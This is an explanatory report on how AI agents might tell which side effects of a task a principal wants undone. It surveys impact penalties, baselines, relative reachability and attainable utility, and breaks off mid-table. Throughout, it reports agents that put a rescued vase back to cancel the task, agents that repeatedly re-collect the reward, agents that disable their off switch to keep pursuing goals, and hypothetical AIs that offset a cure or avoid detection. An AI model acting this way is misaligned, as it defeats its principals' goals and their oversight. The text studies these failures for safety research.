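# How an AI agent can infer which side effects of a requested action its principal wants compensated

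## The problem of consequences nobody mentioned

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on someone's behalf. Almost any action changes more than the request named. The person who made the request would want some of these extra changes reversed and would be annoyed if others were, and for many of them the agent can't tell which without asking. Most research on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score, and relies largely on small invented examples.

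Two of these cases call for opposite behavior from the agent. In one, someone sends an agent to the shop. The agent has to open the front door to leave, and the person wants it closed again because an open door lets in strangers, or wind that knocks over a vase. In the other, someone tells an agent to take a vase off a conveyor belt, where it would otherwise fall off the end and break. Nobody wants the agent to put the vase back afterward, but *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a simulated agent with a penalty for changing things did so.

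In the forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), Victoria Krakovna compares the two cases and concludes that whether the agent should reverse an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task's objective. This rule gives the right answer in both cases, but it assumes that somebody knows what the objective includes, and an instruction like "go to the shop" leaves much of the objective unstated.

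### Terms

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. A *side effect* is a consequence of the agent's action that the principal did not ask for. A *task effect* is a consequence that is part of what the principal wanted from the task, whether or not the principal stated it; the survival of the vase is one, though the instruction mentioned only the belt. An *instrumental effect* is a change the agent makes only as a means to an end, such as the open door. *Offsetting* is acting to undo or compensate for an effect of one's own earlier action. This literature often uses the word negatively. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe offsetting as the agent covering up its tracks, but then argue that some of it is desirable.

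Under these definitions, an agent that has only the instruction cannot tell an unstated task effect from an unwanted side effect, because the instruction mentions neither.

They also apply only to what the agent causes. Doing nothing can end badly, but according to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), the agent does not cause those outcomes and they do not count as its side effects.

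### Avoid, leave, offset or ask

An agent has four options for an effect nobody requested. It can avoid the effect by doing the task another way, such as walking around a vase, leave the effect in place, offset it afterwards, or ask the principal, which takes the principal's time. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine an office-cleaning robot that ought to treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone. Asking people whether they have lost anything is a useful check, but the robot can perhaps do this only occasionally. The paper also supports leaving some effects in place, since there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

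Avoiding and offsetting were already separate constraints in an older tradition, classical planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, defined a constraint called *dont-disturb* for conditions the agent must never break and another called *restore* for conditions it may break on the way but must repair by the end. Write $W_0$ for the description of the world at the start, $W_j$ for the world after the $j$-th action, $W_n$ for the world when the plan is complete and $G$ for the goal. For a condition $C$, applied to any particular objects, the two constraints are:

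$$\text{dont-disturb}(C):\quad \text{if } W_0 \models C \text{ then } W_j \models C \text{ for every } j$$

$$\text{restore}(C):\quad \text{if } W_0 \models C \text{ then } W_n \models C \text{ or } G \models \neg C$$

The symbol $\models$ means "entails". Weld and Etzioni illustrate the first constraint with a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% but must not delete files that have no backup on tape. The agent can archive a file before deleting it or look for another plan, and it should refuse the order if no safe plan exists. Their examples of *restore* are hanging up phones, closing drawers, and recompressing files one had to uncompress.

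The last clause of *restore*, "or $G \models \neg C$", matters most here. It exempts the agent from restoring any condition that the goal contradicts, so if a user orders a file uncompressed, the agent leaves it uncompressed. This is an early version of the exemption the rescued vase needs, but it covers only what the goal literally says. If the user orders a search of the file and hopes to read it afterwards without saying so, the agent compresses it again. The scheme also assumes that a designer has listed the conditions worth restoring.

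Weld and Etzioni's planner first finds a safe way to reach the goal and only then adds clean-up goals, dropping any it cannot meet. They noticed two problems with this. Cleaning can make new mess, as when wiping the counter drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner has to check its clean-up actions too. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that the planner may choose a route that leaves a mess nothing can clean before it considers clean-up, even when another route would leave no mess. An agent that relies on offsetting therefore has to consider it before acting. Weld and Etzioni reported that the second problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, which they attributed partly to most actions in kitchens and file systems being easy to reverse.

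When an agent can't reverse an effect, it can sometimes compensate for it in another way. It can close a door it opened, but it can only replace a broken vase. A replacement is enough if the principal just wanted something to put flowers in, but not if they valued that particular vase. Undoing an action can also come too late. If wind from the open door has already knocked the vase over, closing the door won't repair the damage.

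Software agents run into the same boundary. *Planarian* (2026), which presents a system for saving and recovering agents' working state, gives deleted files, wrong packages and incorrect database writes as examples of the harm an agent's commands can do before the user notices. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, the system takes snapshots of local state. For changes on remote machines, it records compensating actions and replays them on rollback. Such compensation still depends on how the outside provider handles an effect that has already left the machine. Recovery tools of this kind provide a way to offset changes, but somebody still has to decide which changes were unwanted.

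### The agent's situation as a mathematical model

Most of the work in this report models the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states $S$ that the world can be in and a set of actions $A$ that the agent can take. A transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $r$ scores the agent's actions or the states it reaches, and a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$.

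"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the state records only that the door is open, an agent deciding what to offset cannot tell from the state who opened the door.

Krakovna and colleagues add a do-nothing action, the *noop*, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. We can then ask what would have happened if the agent had stayed idle, and so separate the agent's effects from other events.

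The shopping errand fits the model. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for arriving at the shop and 0 for anything else. Opening the door and walking takes two steps, while also closing the door takes three. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the careless trip is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the careful one $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. The best policy leaves the door open because the reward doesn't depend on the door and discounting gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. Amodei and colleagues describe the general pattern. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference about the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

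### Why the unstated part is hard to write down

A designer could add a penalty for open doors. Amodei and colleagues consider a similar penalty for a robot that carries a box across a room and might knock over a vase of water in its path. They worry that the robot could do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out a socket or damaging the walls. No designer can list all of these in advance.

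Lindner and colleagues express this by splitting the principal's reward into a task part, $R^{\text{task}}(s)$, and an environment part, $R^{\text{env}}(s)$, which covers how the agent should behave in its surroundings whatever the task. Designers get the environment part wrong more easily because it has to cover everything outside the task that could end badly, whereas they have naturally thought about the task itself. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, add that people forget to state these preferences because their surroundings already satisfy them. For example, someone whose vases are all intact has no reason to think about breaking them.

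Wishes that the principal never stated can fall in either the environment part or the task part. Lindner and colleagues observe that a task's consequences are often the reason for doing the task, and that in all but simple cases a designer cannot attach a reward to each consequence. A typical reward function omits both the closed door, which belongs to the environment part, and the surviving vase, which belongs to the task part.

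People who hire other people face the same gap and mostly cope. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the box-carrying robot with a human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases. The contract also has implied terms, which the worker fills in from a shared knowledge of what society will sanction, and the employer can rely on this when writing an incomplete contract. In a harder variant, the contract sets a deadline that the worker cannot meet without knocking over the vase. The worker then has to use common sense to judge how much the deadline matters, as well as to recognize that vases matter. An artificial agent needs some substitute for that knowledge, and the methods in the rest of this report differ mainly in which substitute they offer.

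An earlier form of this difficulty is the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 when they were trying to express the effects of actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. If a red object is painted blue and then moved to the garden, one can deduce that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. One can add a rule for each property an action leaves unchanged, but $M$ actions and $N$ properties would need nearly $MN$ such rules, or almost 100,000 for a hundred actions and a thousand properties.

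Logicians answered the frame problem with a default called the "common sense law of inertia", which assumes that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. Making this precise took years, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls the technical problem more or less solved. An agent could use a similar default for side effects and assume that the principal wants everything unchanged except what the task requires. But the frame problem concerns what does stay the same, while the side-effects problem concerns what should. An agent can check a prediction about an object's colour by looking at the object, but it can't check an assumption about the principal's preferences that way, and may not discover a mistake unless the principal complains.

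The frame problem led philosophers to a broader puzzle about relevance, which is still in dispute. The encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. The relevant consequence is that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that part of the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. To extend the example, the robot should put the cup back after cleaning, but it would be absurd to put it straight back after making tea. The cup moves the same way in both cases, and only the purpose determines whether the robot should reverse that movement.

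### Why irreversibility is not the test

Forbidding or even just penalising everything the agent cannot undo fails because the principal does not mind every irreversible effect. Krakovna and colleagues give two examples. In one, an agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands in the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette. By default, the first agent will break the vase and the second will break eggs, but the principal minds only about the vase. A strict rule that the agent must always be able to return to the starting state would prohibit making the omelette, however large the reward.

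Softening the rule into a reward for reversibility causes a different failure, as Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2020. Breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire both make the starting state unreachable, so the agent loses the same reward for either. Once the task requires breaking an egg, the agent loses no more reward by burning the kitchen. Weld and Etzioni had raised the question of quantity in 1994. They granted that making an omelette requires breaking some eggs, but asked, "How many?" Breaking two eggs may be part of the task while breaking the other ten in the box is a waste, even though each egg breaks in the same way.

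The eggs differ from the vase in the path because the agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, but can reach B without breaking the vase if it takes slightly longer. Necessity is a better test than irreversibility, but it determines only whether the agent can avoid an effect, not what the agent should do about an effect it couldn't avoid. Comparing the two opening cases with the other two shows this limit.

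| Effect | Can the agent reverse it? | Can it do the task without it? | What the principal wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the vase in the path | No | Yes | Avoid it |
| Breaking eggs for the omelette | No | No | Leave it |
| Opening the front door | Yes | No | Offset it |
| Taking the vase off the belt | Yes | No | Leave it |

The door and the rescued vase have the same entries in both middle columns. An agent could know which changes it can reverse and which ones the task makes unavoidable, and still treat the two alike. To tell them apart, it needs to know the purpose of the task.

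## Penalising every change the agent makes, 2016–2017

The first proposals in machine learning were meant to work without the agent knowing the purpose of the task. The agent would lose some reward for every change it made, wanted or unwanted, so it would prefer the way of doing the task that changed the least.

Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 for penalising the changes an agent makes. The present state of the world may already reflect what people want, so a change that nobody chose is more likely to make things worse than better. Side effects are also similar across tasks. Neither a painting robot nor a cleaning robot should knock over furniture, so a remedy that works for one might work for the other.

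*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed five remedies for side effects. A designer could write a formula for "change to the environment" and penalise the agent by it, or have the agent learn such a formula from many tasks. The third remedy was to penalise influence, so that a cleaning robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water there. According to the paper, a standard measure of influence called *empowerment* would fail because it measures, in bits, how precisely an agent's actions control what happens next. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, since the agent can only press it or not. An agent penalised for empowerment might also smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. The last two remedies were to model the interests of everyone affected, and to leave the agent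 unsure of its reward but inclined to believe that random changes are bad.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) developed the first remedy with far more powerful systems in mind. Such a system might filter spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy a patient's cancer cells by killing her. They hoped that a single penalty on impact could replace a list of forbidden plans, which would have to grow as the AI became more capable.

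### The general formula and the penalty weight

Lindner and colleagues later wrote most methods of this kind in one form. Apart from the letters, it is:

$$R(s_t) = r(s_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $r$ is the reward the designer specified. The deviation measure $d$ gives a number for the difference between the actual state and the baseline state $b_t$. The penalty weight $\beta$ sets how much that number counts. It also converts the number into units of reward, so someone has to decide how many points to deduct for a broken vase, for example.

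Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from across a room, and a vase stands on the direct path. Let the deviation be the number of objects whose final state differs from the baseline. The direct path earns a reward of 10 and changes two objects, the parcel and the vase. A detour is slower and earns 8, but changes only the parcel. Doing nothing earns 0 and changes nothing.

| β | Direct path (10 − 2β) | Detour (8 − β) | Doing nothing | What the robot does |
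|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Takes the detour |
| 9 | −8 | −1 | 0 | Stays put |

The robot behaves well for any β between 2 and 8, but a safe range does not always exist. If the detour is so slow that it earns only 4 points, the robot breaks the vase when β is below 5 and stays put when β is above 5. It never takes the detour, because the detour earns 4 points per changed object and the direct path earns 5.

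Armstrong and Levinstein thought it unsafe to set β by starting so high that the agent does nothing and then lowering it until the agent does something useful. A designer might lower β a million times while the agent still does nothing, and the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. They also feared that there might be no safe range, because every useful action might have a large impact. If people can tell that the AI has acted, they will report and discuss it, and this alone could affect economic policy or the future of AI research.

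They recommended capping the task reward, so that the agent could never justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain. The cap doesn't help the designer find β. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) still called finding it an open problem. They added that designers might not notice when they had left the safe range, since the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designers cannot.

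### Comparing the world with how it started

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. Amodei and colleagues called this approach "very naive", because the agent would resist every change, including those that other people make. If someone eats an apple while a robot is cleaning the kitchen, the robot is penalised because the apple is gone. It could avoid the penalty by keeping the person away from the fruit bowl. That would be interference, which Krakovna and colleagues later tested for in an experiment called Sushi.

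Returning to the starting state is useful when a robot is practising. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) wanted robots to attempt a task many times without a person resetting everything after each attempt. Their agent learns a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which then puts things back and earns reward for reaching states like the initial ones.

The reset policy also has a veto. Before the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the program computes $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, an estimate of how much reset reward the agent can still collect after that action. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this is the probability that the reset will succeed. The program allows the action only if

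$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

and otherwise hands control to the reset policy. A person steps in only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

In a small grid containing squares that the agent could not leave, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. In a simulation where a robot arm pushes a puck, the agent learned somewhat more slowly than a standard agent but reached the same reward with half the manual resets. A simulated running "cheetah" that could jump off a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended with a substantially higher reward.

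An agent can therefore learn which of its actions it can undo, without anyone writing rules about cliffs, but it doesn't learn which ones it should undo. In another of the experiments, the agent had to catch a ball in a cup. An agent with no reset policy held on to the ball once it had caught it, because that earned the maximum reward, so it never learned to catch a ball that started below the cup. The agent with a reset policy took the ball out after each attempt and learned the skill. Taking the ball out is right during practice, but it undoes the result that a principal who wants the ball in the cup asked for.

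Eysenbach and colleagues also assume that the agent can reset from at least one of the states that earn the maximum reward. This excludes tasks such as making an omelette, because the eggs can't be unbroken. Their agent tries to return to the starting state, so in a shared house it would also try to put back things that the residents had moved.

### Comparing it with a world without the agent

To account for other people's actions, Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future under a passive policy, such as standing still. The robot is then not penalised for the missing apple, since the person would have eaten it anyway. But they pointed out that stopping is not always passive, for instance when a robot is carrying a heavy box. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause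 a crash.

Armstrong and Levinstein chose as their baseline the world in which the AI is never successfully switched on. To define that world precisely for the AI, they imagine that the switch-on signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ denotes the signal's arrival and $\neg X$ its failure to arrive. The AI has low impact if the world given $X$ is not too different from the world given $\neg X$. The chance of failure can be as small as the designers like, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely the condition is.

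This baseline differs slightly from the initial inaction baseline of later work, in which the agent is present but idle, because a machine's mere presence can affect people. Armstrong and Levinstein would therefore seal the AI in a box, so that nobody outside can see whether it is running and only its decisions make a difference.

The baseline has a loophole, because the designers would probably try again if the signal failed. In *Low impact*, an undated page on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a related problem that he credits to Armstrong. Two AIs have the same task, and each will take over if the other stops. Each calculates that the result would be nearly the same without it, so it counts its own impact as almost nothing, however much the two change together.

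### Measuring the difference

Whatever the baseline, the designer has to decide which differences from it count. Every action has some physical impact, because it moves atoms that go on to move others. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed several ways to ignore trivial effects but tested none of them in experiments.

They called the first "twenty billion questions". The designer lists millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write $V_w$ for the list of answers in a possible world $w$. The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any list of answers:

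$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

The AI only estimates these quantities, so nobody has to measure them. The designer has to leave out any that are tied too closely to the AI, such as its own electricity use. The hope was that an AI that tried to seize power would inevitably disturb some of the remaining quantities. An AI that already controlled the world could set every quantity to its expected value, so the penalty has to restrain it before it gains that control.

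Using probabilities also deals with some accidental effects. In one of their examples, the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice rather than Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by that vote. The effect is large, but it should count as low impact because many small things could have decided so close an election, and the AI could not have predicted that breakfast would. Yudkowsky was uneasy about excusing unpredictable effects, and asked on Arbital whether an AI could then release poisons as long as it didn't know who would be hurt.

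A second measure asks how informative the AI's activation is. Take a large set $\mathcal{U}$ of goals that people might have, each expressed as a function $u'$ that scores outcomes, and a large set $\mathcal{F}$ of other facts about the world. The penalty is the most that learning $X$ rather than $\neg X$ could change the expected score of any goal, given any selection $S$ of those facts:

$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\; S \subset \mathcal{F}} \left| \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S, X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S, \neg X) \right|$$

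If the AI has little impact, learning that somebody switched it on should barely change our predictions of how any of these goals will fare.

The third measure treats an AI's impact as low if it is hard to detect. If no record survives of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner who receives a growing random sample of the evidence left in the world, say, fifty years later. They define $\rho$ as the fraction of the evidence the reasoner needs to find one of two hypotheses, AI on or AI off, more than ten times better supported than the other. A stealthier AI has a higher $\rho$. Their formula sets the penalty equal to $\rho$, which would penalise AIs more for being harder to detect, so a working version would have to make the penalty fall as $\rho$ rises.

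### The choice of features is a choice of values

Naiff and Goel use an example from Armstrong, which they call the orbit imbalance problem, to show why impact can't be defined in purely physical terms. An AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will significantly shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact means the amount of mass displaced, killing every human is trivial by comparison. People disagree with that ranking because they care about lives and are indifferent to small shifts in orbits. A designer can get a sensible measure by leaving orbits off the list and putting human survival on it, but this requires a judgement about what matters, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

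Ordinary cases need the same judgement. Amodei and colleagues note that a designer can describe a spinning fan as either constant or constantly changing. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It can choose among reactions, some with harmless waste and some with toxic waste. If the toxic reaction produces slightly less waste by weight, the AI prefers it. No value of β solves the problem, because the AI closes the plant if β is high and risks a toxic release if β is low.

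A poor choice of features can also stop the penalty from affecting how the agent does the task. Suppose the deviation measure includes the exact state of the weather, and any movement eventually changes it by the same amount $D$, which is so large that other changes are negligible. In the parcel example, the direct path then scores $10 - \beta D$ and the detour $8 - \beta D$. The robot breaks the vase if $\beta$ is small and doesn't move if $\beta$ is large, but it never takes the detour.

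Naiff and Goel still think impact may be easier to learn than values as a whole. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it is a large change, and if they disagree about its size, the designer can use the highest estimate. A feature can also be useful even if nobody cares about it for its own sake, because disturbing it usually disturbs something they do care about. This is a reasonable defense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, but it helps much less in the front door and rescued vase examples, where the changes are small.

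### Early warnings that the agent would cancel the benefit

A penalty on all change also covers the change the principal asked for. In the parcel example, suppose the robot collects its reward on delivery and can then carry the parcel back without losing points. If it takes the detour and returns the parcel, it keeps its 8 points and ends with a deviation of zero. This is its best plan for any β above 2, including 9, where it previously stayed put. Raising β to make the robot more careful therefore makes it undo the delivery.

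On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes the same failure with higher stakes. An AI that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible might kill enough people to keep the world's death rate where it was. One that has to paint every car pink might obscure people's vision so that they don't notice. These offsetting actions would prevent "the consequences that were the point of the plan in the first place".

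Yudkowsky considered exempting everything that follows from completing the task, but if the pink paint consisted of self-replicating machines, this would exempt their spread too. Another possibility was to exempt only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. This would exempt people noticing their painted cars, which almost any pink paint would cause, but not the spread of self-replicating machines. However, if a typical nuclear plant shutdown released some radioactivity, the rule would also exempt a leak when someone asked an AI to shut down a plant, and we would want the AI to work hard to prevent one. Yudkowsky thought it might be impossible to separate acceptable consequences from bad ones without bringing in values, in which case the approach would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

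Armstrong and Levinstein faced the same conflict, since a low-impact AI would refuse to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. They argued that people can describe the benefit they want much better than all the harms they fear, so the designer can explicitly exempt that benefit from the penalty. One version exempts the content of the AI's message and penalises everything else, which leaves the content unchecked. In another, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at the asteroid. Each is designed to consider only the case where the other is switched off, in which the laser would miss and its own answer would change little. Both therefore give correct answers, and the laser hits. Like Weld and Etzioni's exemption for whatever the goal contradicts, these schemes protect only the benefits that someone has specified.

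Yudkowsky's fallback was to have the AI sort a plan's effects by size and ask its operators about the large ones. In the discussion attached to *Low impact*, LessWrong's later copy of the page, a commenter proposes that the AI should instead learn to predict which changes a person would call problematic. Size would still be useful evidence. If 1% of big changes matter to people, an AI that can recognise a big change can at least assign it a 1% chance of mattering. The reply is that people can check only a limited number of effects. Ten checkers who each do 4 detailed and 40 quick checks a day can cover 440 effects, so if the AI ranked a catastrophic effect 1,000th on its list of possible problems, nobody would look at it before the AI went ahead.

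## Relative reachability and the incentive to undo the task, 2018–2019

An agent that loses reward for every change it makes can earn the most by delivering a parcel, collecting the reward for delivery, and then carrying the parcel back. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind produced the same behavior in a simulation with a vase on a conveyor belt and tried to find out which part of the penalty caused it.

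Krakovna and colleagues treated the baseline $b_t$ and the deviation measure $d$ in the penalty formula as two separate choices. Earlier methods, such as the reset agent of Eysenbach and colleagues, had fixed both together. By changing one and keeping the other, Krakovna and colleagues could tell which choice caused each kind of bad behavior. They looked for interference, offsetting, and insensitivity to magnitude, where the agent is penalized as much for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

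### Three baselines

Write $s_t^{(k)}$ for the state the world would be in at time $t$ if the agent had acted normally until time $k$ and done nothing since. The three baselines are then:

$$\text{starting state:}\quad b_t = s_0$$

$$\text{initial inaction:}\quad b_t = s_t^{(0)}$$

$$\text{stepwise inaction:}\quad b_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$$

Suppose the agent takes a vase off a moving belt at step 3, and we measure its impact at step 10. The starting-state baseline contains an intact vase at the beginning of the belt. The initial inaction baseline contains a broken vase, because without the agent the vase would have fallen off the end. The stepwise baseline contains an intact vase where the agent put it, because the imagined world splits off from the real one only at step 9.

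Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency*. They read each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that someone had already arranged things well when the agent arrived. The initial inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange them well. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does. If someone buys flowers because the agent saved a vase, the flowers differ from the initial inaction baseline for as long as they last, but under the stepwise baseline they can count against the agent only once, as a foreseeable result of saving the vase.

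### Reachability and relative reachability

A deviation measure could compare the positions of objects, but then a designer has to choose the objects. Krakovna and colleagues compared what the agent can still bring about. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, distance stops mattering and $R$ becomes the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach $y$. This is *undiscounted* reachability.

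The simplest deviation measure built on this is *unreachability*, the difficulty of getting from the actual state to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; b_t) = 1 - R(s_t; b_t)$$

It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so further damage costs nothing. *Relative reachability* avoids this by considering every state in the set $S$ of possible states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(b_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

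Relative reachability measures how much harder each state is to reach from the actual state than it would have been from the baseline, averaged over all states. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

Krakovna and colleagues work through a world with two vases, in which the agent can break either one and can't repair them. There are four states: both intact (A), only the first vase broken (B), only the second broken (C), and both broken (D). The undiscounted reachabilities are:

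| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let the baseline be A. If the agent breaks the first vase, the world is in B, and

$$d_{RR}(B; A) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(1-0) + (1-1) + (1-0) + (1-1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

After breaking the first vase, the agent can no longer reach A or C. If it then breaks the second, it also loses B, and the deviation rises to ¾. Unreachability is 1 in both cases, so an agent using that measure has no reason to spare the second vase.

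The measure also detects when the agent breaks one vase in place of another. Suppose the second vase would have broken anyway, so the baseline is C, but the agent saves it and breaks the first, ending in B. The agent can reach two states from B and could have reached two from C, so counting reachable states shows no change. Relative reachability gives ¼ because the agent can no longer reach C.

Discounting means that reversible changes are penalized too. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the deviation for breaking one vase falls only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.4975, but a change that takes ten steps to undo is now penalized, which it wasn't without discounting. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of an agent that could mend the vase it broke. Mending takes time, so the states with an intact vase are still harder to reach than if the agent had walked around the vase.

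Relative reachability needs no list of important objects, but it still requires judgements about what matters. The formula weights every state equally, whereas people care far more about keeping some states available than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state its own weight, which the agent could learn from human feedback.

### Attainable utility

Turner and colleagues measured a different ability, the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals. They argued that a broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and spilled paint with every goal that needs a clean floor. The goal the designer should have given the agent is probably among those affected. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals may therefore remain able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down.

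The designer supplies a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, each of which scores states in its own way. Let $V_i(s)$ be the *attainable utility* of the $i$-th function, the highest total score the agent could get from state $s$ if it pursued that function alone. As Krakovna and colleagues write it, the deviation is the average change:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{i} \big|V_i(b_t) - V_i(s_t)\big|$$

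Relative reachability and attainable utility are both cases of one general formula:

$$d(s_t; b_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(b_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

In relative reachability, $x$ runs over states, $V_x$ is the reachability of state $x$, and $f$ keeps decreases and discards increases. In attainable utility, $x$ runs over auxiliary reward functions and $f$ takes the absolute value. If each auxiliary function gives 1 point for one state only, and the agent can collect that point only once, the attainable utilities are reachabilities. In this sense, attainable utility generalises relative reachability. It can also use goals that no single state captures, and the designer needs only a sample of them, whereas exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states.

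Turner and colleagues penalized absolute changes in an agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals, rather than only decreases, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. If someone is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch leaves it better able to pursue all those goals than being off would, so a measure that counts only decreases gives no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that under absolute changes, an agent also loses reward for increases people would welcome. Rescuing a vase, for example, keeps states available that would otherwise have disappeared.

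### Why the agent puts the vase back

In the Vase environment, a vase moves along a belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Krakovna said on AXRP that in an early version the agent kept taking the vase off and putting it back to collect the reward again. She changed the layout so that the agent can never catch up with a vase it has put back on the belt. She called this fix "hacky", but it made a second reward impossible, so any agent that still put the vase back did so because of the penalty.

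A simplified calculation shows the agent's reasons. Suppose the agent uses the initial inaction baseline and has removed the vase with 17 steps left. Because the vase is intact but would be broken in the baseline world, the agent is penalized at every step, say by 0.1.

- If it leaves the vase alone, it pays 17 × 0.1 = 1.7 and ends with 48.3.
- If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks within three steps, it pays about 0.3 and ends with 49.7.
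- If it never touches the vase, it ends with 0.

The agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting its reward and then putting the vase back, which destroys it. Changing the penalty weight doesn't help. With a penalty of $c$ per step, leaving the vase safe is worth $50 - 17c$ and putting it back is worth $50 - 3c$, which is higher for every positive $c$. Once $c$ exceeds about 16.7, the agent prefers not to touch the vase at all, and the vase still breaks.

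The cost per step depends on the deviation measure. Consider a reduced version with three states: the vase is safe beside the belt, or on the belt, or broken. The agent can put a safe vase on the belt in one step, and it breaks one step later. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the broken state has a reachability of $0.99^2 = 0.9801$ from the safe state and of 1 from the baseline, where the vase is already broken. The other two states are out of reach from the baseline, so a measure that counts only decreases ignores them. The deviation is

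$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1 - 0.9801) \approx 0.0066$$

With a penalty weight of 15, this comes to the 0.1 in the sum above. The agent is paying because it now takes two steps to obtain a broken vase. Other versions of relative reachability give different amounts:

| Version of relative reachability | Deviation while the vase is safe | Deviation once it is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, decreases only | 0.0066 | 0 |
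| Discounted, absolute changes | 0.67 | 0 |
| Undiscounted, decreases only | 0 | 0 |
| Undiscounted, absolute changes | 0.67 | 0 |

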